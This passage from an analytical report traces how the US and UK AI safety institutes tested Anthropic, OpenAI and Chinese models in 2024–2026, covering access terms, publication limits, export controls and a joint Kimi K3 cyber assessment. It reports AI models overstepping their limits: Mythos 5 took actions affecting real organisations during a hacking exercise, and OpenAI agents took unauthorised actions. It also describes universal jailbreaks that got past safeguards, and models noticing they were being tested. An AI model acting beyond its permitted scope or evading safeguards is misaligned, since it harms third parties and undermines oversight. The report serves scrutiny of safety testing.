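The most diplomatic passage appears only in the Claude summary, because only that exercise covered safeguards. NIST writes that what counts as a harmful request "is often subjective", and that approaches to defining acceptable use differ between places, "including between the United States and the United Kingdom". The two countries have different speech laws, for example, so a model could properly refuse a request in one country that it should answer in the other. With this caveat, the institutes could report that safeguards had failed without agreeing on everything a model ought to refuse. The caveat matters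 less for the gravest requests, such as help with a biological weapon, which both governments would want a model to refuse.

### The British biology findings

Biology is the only area where US AISI published its findings and UK AISI did not. UK AISI stated each time that it was not publishing its findings "at this time", and it does not appear to have published them since. It gave no specific reason, so the explanations below are inferences.

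The UK institute most likely disclosed less than US AISI because its results were more sensitive. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the institute could not release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material". A detailed account of which steps a model can explain in making a dangerous pathogen would be useful to someone looking for that help. US AISI had less sensitive material to withhold, since it used public questions about ordinary laboratory research. The two institutes may therefore have had the same policy on dangerous information but run different kinds of tests.

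UK AISI may also have wanted to keep its questions secret so that it could reuse them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because it published scores for hacking tasks while keeping the tasks private. It could have done the same for biology, unless even a single score would have revealed too much.

Alternatively, a developer may have objected. The evidence points slightly against this, because UK AISI withheld the same area for two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, and both summaries use the same sentence. A British policy would explain that more simply than separate objections would, but both companies could have insisted on the same condition in their agreements. The institute may also not have trusted its results yet, although it was willing to publish rough ones in other areas.

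Outsiders do not know who else saw the findings. US AISI may have seen them if British secrecy rules and the developers' terms allowed it, since the institutes interpreted their results together. The companies may have received only some of the findings, because UK AISI had not yet decided how to share those related to national security.

The case shows that each institute controlled its own results. UK AISI could withhold its results for a whole area while US AISI still published its own, and the joint report noted the omission.

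### Who could change or stop a report

No public document names the official in either government who approved the reports. The title pages list the two institutes and their parent bodies but no individual authors. At UK AISI, research directors and outside advisers reviewed the preregistered drafts for quality, but somebody else may have made the final decision to publish. It is also unknown whether ministers, security agencies or the White House saw the text before it was published.

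It is also unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI had any right to edit, delay or block the reports. Even if the developers had no such right, the institutes had reason to show them the text before publication, because officials who disclose a trade secret can break the law.

The reports' content offers only weak clues about whether the companies influenced the text. The institutes published the unflattering finding that users could routinely get around Anthropic's safeguards, so if the company had a veto, it did not use it there. The o1 report contains several cautions that favour OpenAI, including one that a version with better tool use might score higher. OpenAI could have asked for these, but careful testers would have included them anyway.

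OpenAI's contracts with private testers are an example of a strict arrangement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contract terms that require a tester to submit its work "for review and approval in writing" before publication. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract terms are themselves confidential.

These excerpts treat unreleased models, including individual snapshots, and their outputs as confidential. One allows researchers to publish results from the public version of a model but requires OpenAI's approval for results from any other version, even after the finished model has come out. If US AISI and UK AISI had accepted the same terms, they would have needed OpenAI's permission for the entire o1 report. There is no evidence that they accepted them. The excerpts come from agreements with suppliers, and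 OpenAI lists its work with the two institutes separately.

### The terms for outside evaluators in 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more about what private evaluators could publish than anyone had disclosed about the institutes in 2024. These "embedded" evaluators work inside the company and have access to more than a finished model. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that no standards yet existed for how they should report their findings.

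Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

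A right to redact can let a developer remove much of a report even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

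METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to state whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to take METR's word for much of the argument, but they knew which parts.

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (an AI research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. These terms give the assessors more freedom than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, which required written approval.

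Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, with findings for both OpenAI and the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo secured the right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This could prove important because NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised.

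| Arrangement | What the developer can do to a publication | What testers can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI and UK AISI, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's private testers, contract excerpts from 2025 | Review it and refuse approval | Contract terms are confidential |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Require redactions, but not veto conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
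| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The 2026 evaluators saw far more confidential material than the methods in the joint reports required, so their terms cannot show what the institutes agreed to two years earlier. Neither joint report includes a statement like METR's on whether the developer removed anything. UK AISI disclosed that it had withheld its own biology findings, but a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI also asked for cuts.

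## Continuing access and separate assignments in 2025

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI let the institutes test their safeguards over several months, instead of only shortly before a launch. UK AISI had suggested a move in this direction in its October 2024 essay, where it wrote that a more sophisticated approach would test models at intervals throughout their life, for instance after a major update or when a developer connects a released model to new tools.

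Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from two company posts of 12 September 2025. Anthropic wrote that its work with the institutes had begun as consultations and had grown into a partnership with access "at various stages of model development". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers the testing of two products the company released that summer.

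### Separate assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI's post divides the work by system and problem. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer by itself. It looked at whether an outsider could take control of the agent and harm its user. UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop users from misusing ChatGPT Agent and the language model GPT-5 for biological harm.

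Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI staff learn how the system was built, but they carried out their attacks on the released product. They found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

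UK AISI's work began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tested it again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to the institute's findings.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) records four rounds of this work. The first used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. Testers found seven universal attacks (methods that reliably bypass safeguards for many different requests) that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. This resembles the proxy testing that UK AISI had considered in 2024, though OpenAI does not say how many attacks on the older system failed on the newer one. By September, the institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen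 detailed reports on weaknesses in the two products. In response, OpenAI changed the products and how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its filters.

The split was less strict than the September post suggests. According to the ChatGPT Agent card, CAISI also had early access to prototypes for testing the biological safeguards, though only UK AISI received non-public information about them. The GPT-5 system card states that both institutes tested the model's safeguards and its hacking, biological and chemical abilities. CAISI did so under a "newly signed, updated agreement", whose text does not appear to be public. The institutes therefore continued to test OpenAI's models in parallel, as they had in 2024, and took on the separate assignments in addition.

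Nobody has explained who chose the assignments, but they fit the institutes' expertise and instructions. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes a presidential instruction to help protect American companies from AI security risks, including hackers. UK AISI had a team of biosecurity specialists and specialists in attacking AI safeguards.

### Shared work on Anthropic's safeguards

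Anthropic gave both institutes successive versions of the same safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these as language models that monitor users' inputs and Claude's outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. In May 2025 they covered only biological weapons. Each institute tested several versions before release under its own agreement with the company, and testing continued afterwards. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases and held frequent, detailed technical discussions with them.

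The testers found several kinds of weakness. One universal attack led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the redesign to the severity of the weakness, while Anthropic said it wanted to address the whole class of similar weaknesses. Anthropic credits the findings to "government red-teamers" or to both institutes together, so readers cannot tell which institute found what, or whether one confirmed the other's results.

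Anthropic's documents also seem inconsistent about Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August. In the system card addendum, Anthropic wrote that it had not conducted new pre-deployment evaluations with government partners, because the model was only an incremental improvement. In a September post, it listed Opus 4.1 among the models on which both institutes had tested the classifiers before deployment. Both statements can be true if the addendum refers to tests of the model's abilities and the post refers to tests of the classifiers.

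Anthropic's approach was closer to the joint tests of 2024 and, like them, let the institutes check each other's work. However, the safeguard kept changing, and Anthropic published one merged list of findings instead of separate results from each institute. OpenAI's approach avoided duplicated work and let each institute concentrate on what it knew best. But if UK AISI missed a weakness in the biological safeguards, CAISI had less information with which to find it.

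NIST wrote that CAISI completed its work "in partnership with" UK AISI, but did not explain what the partnership involved. UK AISI could have sent CAISI its reports on OpenAI's safeguards, for example, or the two could have shared only general methods.

### The new access compared with the 2024 request

UK AISI received much of the access it had asked for in October 2024. The table compares that request with what the companies said they provided. The OpenAI column describes UK AISI's access, while Anthropic does not distinguish between the two institutes.

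| UK AISI's request in 2024 | OpenAI in 2025 | Anthropic in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful-only version | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards that can be turned on and off | Some safeguards and account bans disabled for testing | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Information about safeguards | Prototypes, design details and internal policy on biological misuse | Prototypes, design details, known weaknesses and internal content policy |
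| The company's own test results | Not mentioned | Internal reports on safeguards |
| Regular technical discussions | Roughly weekly | Daily contact in critical phases |
| A guarantee against logging | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The companies also provided data from their monitoring systems, which the 2024 essay had not specifically requested. OpenAI let UK AISI read the chain of thought of the models that check conversations for danger. Anthropic gave testers its classifiers' scores, which show how close a blocked request came to getting through. Testers learn little from seeing only that a request was blocked.

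This makes testing more efficient but less realistic, because criminals do not have such data. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. Towards the end of the work, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full set of safeguards, and it set off many warnings while developing those techniques. OpenAI argued that it would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

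Those warnings also suggest that OpenAI's systems logged at least part of the testing. The companies' 2023 guarantee against logging is hard to reconcile with joint repair work, because a company must see an attack to block it. The institutes may have kept the guarantee for tests of abilities and given it up for tests of safeguards, but no public document shows whether they did.

Neither company mentions letting testers fine-tune a model or see its internal values. Access to the models themselves was therefore probably still black-box on the scale that Charnock and colleagues use, and the larger change was in the information the companies provided with it. CyberScoop reported that the companies had also shared training data, but neither company's post mentions this. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who work with several developers can inadvertently carry know-how from one to another,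 and by the summer of 2025 UK AISI knew confidential details of the safeguards of two direct competitors.

### Who tested what, and who published it

The 2025 system cards describe both parallel tests and separate assignments. In May, Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 system card that both institutes had conducted "joint pre-deployment testing" of Claude Opus 4 through independent assessments. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied partly on the institutes' analysis. It also planned to give them a minimally redacted copy of its internal report on the model's capabilities.

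According to Anthropic's system cards, the institutes worked on different problems in the autumn. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists UK AISI as an outside tester for misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. In November, according to the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had UK AISI test that model for misalignment too, while CAISI investigated whether it could suggest accurate biological protocols and ideas for new biological threats.

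| System and release | CAISI (US AISI until June) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May | Weapons, hacking and autonomous abilities | The same areas |
| ChatGPT Agent, July | Product security; biological safeguards | Biological safeguards, with deeper access |
| GPT-5, August | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards | The same areas, with deeper access to safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August | Classifiers | Classifiers |
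| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September | No separate section in the card | Misalignment |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | Biology | Misalignment |

None of these tests appears to have led to a full joint report, although Anthropic called the Opus 4 tests "joint". The o1 report of December 2024 seems to have been the last such report on an unreleased model until at least the end of 2025. The companies instead published results in their own documents, and this continued in 2026, when OpenAI gave each institute's hacking tests a separate section in its GPT-5.5 card.

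By September 2025, the companies had replaced the institutes as the main source of published detail. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST's notice, published 13 days after those posts, is equally short and also refers readers to them.

The companies therefore chose what the public learned, and in their posts they mostly pair each weakness with a repair. Neither company says in its post how many weaknesses remained. Withholding details is reasonable when they would help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the claims of progress. For example, OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but the institute does not repeat this on its own page. OpenAI disclosed more in the GPT-5 card, where it said at launch that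 one of UK AISI's attacks got past every layer of protection and that a repair was still under way.

UK AISI published its own broader report in December 2025, based on tests of more than 30 models. According to MLex (2025), testers could still get around every model's safeguards, but needed 40 times longer than in earlier tests. This is useful evidence of a general trend, but it doesn't replace a detailed account of each model.

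### Continuing work and single tests

OpenAI concluded that continuing work can "go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". The evidence supports this for finding and repairing weaknesses. Testers who leave after one round cannot check whether the repair works, and CAISI would have dismissed the faults in ChatGPT Agent as harmless if it had stopped at its first assessment. Work on a safeguard can also benefit several products. For example, GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI did not retest them for that release.

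Timing is another argument for earlier access. METR did not find severe risks when it tested GPT-5 before release, but it noted in findings included in OpenAI's GPT-5 card that if it had, the best time to act would already have passed. Some of the dangers it was studying, such as a model sabotaging research inside the company, arise as soon as staff start using the model.

The research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards and found no way to get a high-quality harmful answer past all of them, while UK AISI, which had more time, found one. This suggests that longer testing helps but doesn't prove it, because UK AISI also had internal documents, data from the monitors and protection from account bans. Its success may owe more to that access than to the extra time. A fair test would give two equally skilled teams the same access, one for a week and the other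 for three months, but the companies' accounts describe no such experiment.

Single tests are better for comparing models. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI documented their Claude tests in detail and gave o1 many of the same tasks two months later. The seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent do not allow such a comparison, because OpenAI changed the safeguards between rounds. Finding seven attacks could mean that the safeguards were weak or that the testers were thorough. Charnock and colleagues also stress that other researchers can repeat a test only if they have lasting access to the same version of a model, which is difficult when the system changes every few weeks.

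Continuing work may also make testers less independent. For the safeguard tests of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the institutes the harmful requests to use, whereas in 2024 the institutes had chosen their own test material. Testers who have spent months helping to improve a safeguard may find it harder to judge it as outsiders. A separate test with fixed questions, preferably run by people who did not help improve the safeguard, would reduce both problems.

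Anthropic acknowledged that single evaluations "provide value" and continued to use them. UK AISI began an eight-day test of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025 and found no attempts by that model or Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage safety research. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 26.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Later testers can compare their results with these, but the Opus 4.5 results apply to the snapshot. Anthropic found that the released version mentioned being tested somewhat more often.

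## Unequal access and a shared report in 2026

The joint tests of 2024 were possible because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to work with both governments. In 2026 the White House began to influence which foreigners could use the newest American models, and for part of the year UK AISI could not count on seeing them before release. During the same months, the two institutes published their most closely integrated report, which was about a Chinese model.

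### New American agreements in May

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that gave it early access to their models. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which began in 2024, were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). The update to OpenAI's MOU may have been the one the company mentioned in August 2025, when CAISI tested GPT-5.

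On the American side, CAISI had no agreement with Google DeepMind until May 2026. It then had agreements with all three companies that had made promises to Sunak in 2023, and with two others.

The texts of the agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how long CAISI gets with a model, whether it may pass findings to another government, or whether the agreements mention UK AISI, which NIST had named as a partner when it announced the first ones. Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were not yet public, and that developers often handed over versions with the safeguards removed. These practices may differ from what the agreements require.

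### Export controls and the executive order

In mid-June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Both products are the same underlying model. Fable has filters that block risky work in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic offers it only to approved users. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said Anthropic disabled both products worldwide because it could not screen users by nationality.

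A ban based on nationality would ordinarily cover British civil servants, including those testing a model for their government. It would also have covered any foreign nationals working for CAISI, although the institute could presumably have given the work to US citizens. Anthropic could have kept a separate connection open for UK AISI if the US government had allowed it. No public document shows that this happened, or whether Britain asked for an exemption.

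The restrictions ended in stages. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that by 27 June Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos for selected organisations. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. According to ITPro, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to settle the matter. The American side therefore ended the dispute with better access than before, and there is no sign of a similar offer to the British.

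UK AISI had extensive access to Mythos 5 by the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute used the model with its cyber safeguards disabled. In nine of them, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it normally did in such tests, but has since stopped doing so. The institute published its own account on 4 August, so it had access by then, but this does not show whether it had access during the ban.

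President Trump also signed an executive order in June that promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government up to 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. Late that month, OpenAI executives said that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The White House had already asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came partly from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

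Officials met the companies on 4 August to finalise the review process. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it would cover only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The government has kept the details secret from everyone but the participating companies, according to an article posted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. That month, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most powerful models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

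As far as outsiders can tell, these measures do not mention a British right to test, but they could easily use up the time for it. UK AISI would have no time to test a model before release if the US government reviewed it for the full 30 days, nobody else could test it during the review, and the developer released it as soon as the review ended. If the review took 20 of the 30 days, the institute would have ten, which is more than it had for the Claude models of 2025 and early 2026 whose testing windows are known. The effect on UK AISI therefore depends on whether the US government insists on going first and how quickly it finishes.

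### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release, although comparable American organisations had received access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro made the narrower claim that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing.

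Both claims are probably too strong. By June 2024 OpenAI had apparently launched models without British testing, and in 2025 Anthropic itself arranged no new government tests of Claude Opus 4.1's abilities. In September 2026, a developer reportedly gave a major model to American testers but withheld it from British ones for the first time.

Neither outlet names the American organisations, but CAISI is an obvious candidate because it has an agreement with the company. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that METR tested the model's ability to speed up AI research and that outside testers may receive helpful-only versions.

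UK AISI could still test Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, from 1 September, when it went on general sale. But Fable's filters block much of the work in hacking and biology that the institute most wants to examine. UK AISI lost the chance to warn Anthropic before the launch and, at least initially, did not have the version best suited to measuring dangerous abilities.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week. The spokesperson added that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cited the newspaper's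 sources as saying that the decision had caused private concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Some officials feared a wider protectionist shift and thought Anthropic was aligning itself with the Trump administration.

### The evidence of American pressure

At that point, American pressure was only a suspicion. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving out UK AISI, but its launch announcement contained a clue. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

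More direct evidence came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official explained that "they're American companies" and called the practice "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

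If the official was right about "every" model, the policy covered Mythos 5.1 and probably explains why Anthropic withheld it. Politico wrote that the company appeared to have complied so far. Still, nobody has published the request or shown that Anthropic received it before 1 September, and the company has not confirmed why it withheld the model.

UK AISI had access to GPT-6 Astra for testing before the public did. This could still fit the official's account if the US government had already finished its own review and OpenAI then gave UK AISI access. OpenAI might also have ignored the request or received it only later. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

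Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was unhappy with UK AISI after that summer's incidents. The institute had published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 four weeks before the launch, and had left its own test connected to the internet. No source reports that this influenced Anthropic. The explanation is less likely because OpenAI still submitted GPT-6 Astra after the institute caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions.

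It is also unclear which other models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September, and called it a second blow to the institute that month. But those models were already out when Politico published its report, and neither company confirmed whether UK AISI had tested them before launch.

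The US government used a legal order in June. In September it reportedly made a request instead, which the companies were presumably free to refuse. But developers had seen Anthropic disable two products worldwide, so they had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. UK AISI had nothing comparable to offer or threaten, because its access rested on voluntary agreements.

The American position resembled the 2023 Bletchley Park statement in one respect. Under that statement, each government would see that its own country's models were tested and would share the results. The September request put the testing part into practice, but no public report shows that CAISI gave UK AISI its findings on Mythos 5.1.

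### Arguments over the British position

The Next Web collected several reactions to the Mythos 5.1 report. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come" and said any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

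Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the United States also loses when UK AISI cannot test a model. The White House's stated concern was that a model good at finding security flaws could endanger US systems, and having more testers before release would show sooner how good the model is. But each additional group with access also adds a risk that the model's findings, or the account used to reach it, could leak. The official's argument for going first makes sense for days or weeks, while defenders repair their systems, but it is a weaker reason to keep an ally's testers out until after release.

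Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that testing should be mandatory, since an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". A British law could require tests before a company sells a model in Britain. It might not have helped in this case, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A law that covered Fable 5.1, which was on general sale, would have given the government more leverage, though a company could respond by delaying its British launch.

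The restriction does not seem to have targeted Britain in particular. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, and it also lacked access to Mythos 5.1. This makes it hard to accept the American lawyer Preston Byrne's suggestion that Britain's regulation of online speech was to blame. The official quoted by Politico gave a reason that would apply to any foreign tester.

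### The reversal in October and the next release

The US government dropped the request within about three weeks of Politico's report. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the administration. Reuters relayed the Telegraph's report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, but had not received a response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic when it published. The reversal did not oblige any company to submit a model.

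The Next Web had suggested judging the September decision by whether UK AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. If it did, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review published on 11 November, shows that the system card has a section on testing by UK AISI. Developers normally publish these cards with the model, so the institute probably had access before release. The section is in the part of the card on alignment, and that placement does not show whether the institute could also test hacking with the safeguards off, as it had with Mythos 5.

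The table summarises what is known about British access to the models in this section.

| Model | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Tested with cyber safeguards off by 4 August; access during the export controls unknown |
| Kimi K3, July | Tested with CAISI after release |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Reportedly none before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested before public release |
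| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Unconfirmed; the US had reportedly asked developers to wait |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Tested, probably before release |

### One report on Kimi K3

The institutes had no such difficulty with Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Anyone could use it, so the institutes did not need an agreement with Moonshot for early access. They published their results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In April 2024, the two governments had promised this kind of joint exercise on a public model.

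Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out, and TechInformed reported that it later did. UK AISI and CAISI therefore probably tested the model on somebody else's servers. They say they ran only a small selection of tests because of the model's "hosting setup", but give no details.

They used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Early stages include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

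The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI almost certainly supplied this test. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute calling it one of "our cyber ranges".

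The comparison models were the most capable American ones and GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
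| Complete attacks on the network | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 never reached the last stage of ExploitBench, so its score of 32 percent must come from the earlier stages. The clearest gap in the results is at that last stage, where the leading models averaged 20 in 41 and Kimi K3 scored zero. If its true rate were the same as theirs, a zero would be practically impossible by chance. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is much smaller but holds in both tests.

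UK AISI and CAISI took the one complete attack on the network as a sign that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network was in some ways easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attack.

The report also places each model on a single scale of hacking ability. It uses an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. On this scale, the difference between two models' scores corresponds to a ratio of odds:

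ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model that scores 400 points higher has a chance of about 91 percent, or odds of ten to one. UK AISI and CAISI calculated Kimi K3's overall score from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models had attempted a wider range of tasks. Kimi K3's score is therefore less certain than theirs and adds no independent evidence to its ExploitBench result.

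The institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards disabled to measure their maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers cannot disable these safeguards, so the institutes needed the American developers' cooperation for the comparison, though they could access Kimi K3 without it. Because the safeguards were disabled, the results do not show which model would be most useful to a criminal. The public versions of the American models have filters against criminal use, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A weaker model may be more dangerous in practice if it complies with requests that a stronger one refuses.

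### What the shared name hides

The Kimi K3 report presents all its findings under the name "UK AISI / CAISI", whereas the 2024 reports had separate sections for each institute. NIST hosts the report and credits its charts to CAISI, while The Last Ones is of British origin. This suggests that both institutes contributed substantially, but outsiders cannot tell which one ran which attempts.

A single set of findings is easier for officials to use. With o1, readers had to reconcile two sets of hacking results that pointed in different directions. But readers of the Kimi K3 report cannot tell whether two teams reached the same result independently or one team did the work and the other endorsed it. That makes the shared report weaker evidence of a cross-check than two separate scores would be.

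The report was also unusual because CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had given this instruction, though CAISI would continue to test models for the government. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared only weeks later. Officials may have made an exception or changed their minds. They may also have seen less reason to withhold a report on a Chinese model, especially when the results showed American models well ahead.

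A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department welcomed the report in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, and noted that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from UK AISI. The former official wrote that CAISI had tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release, but that the results "languish[ed]" for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.
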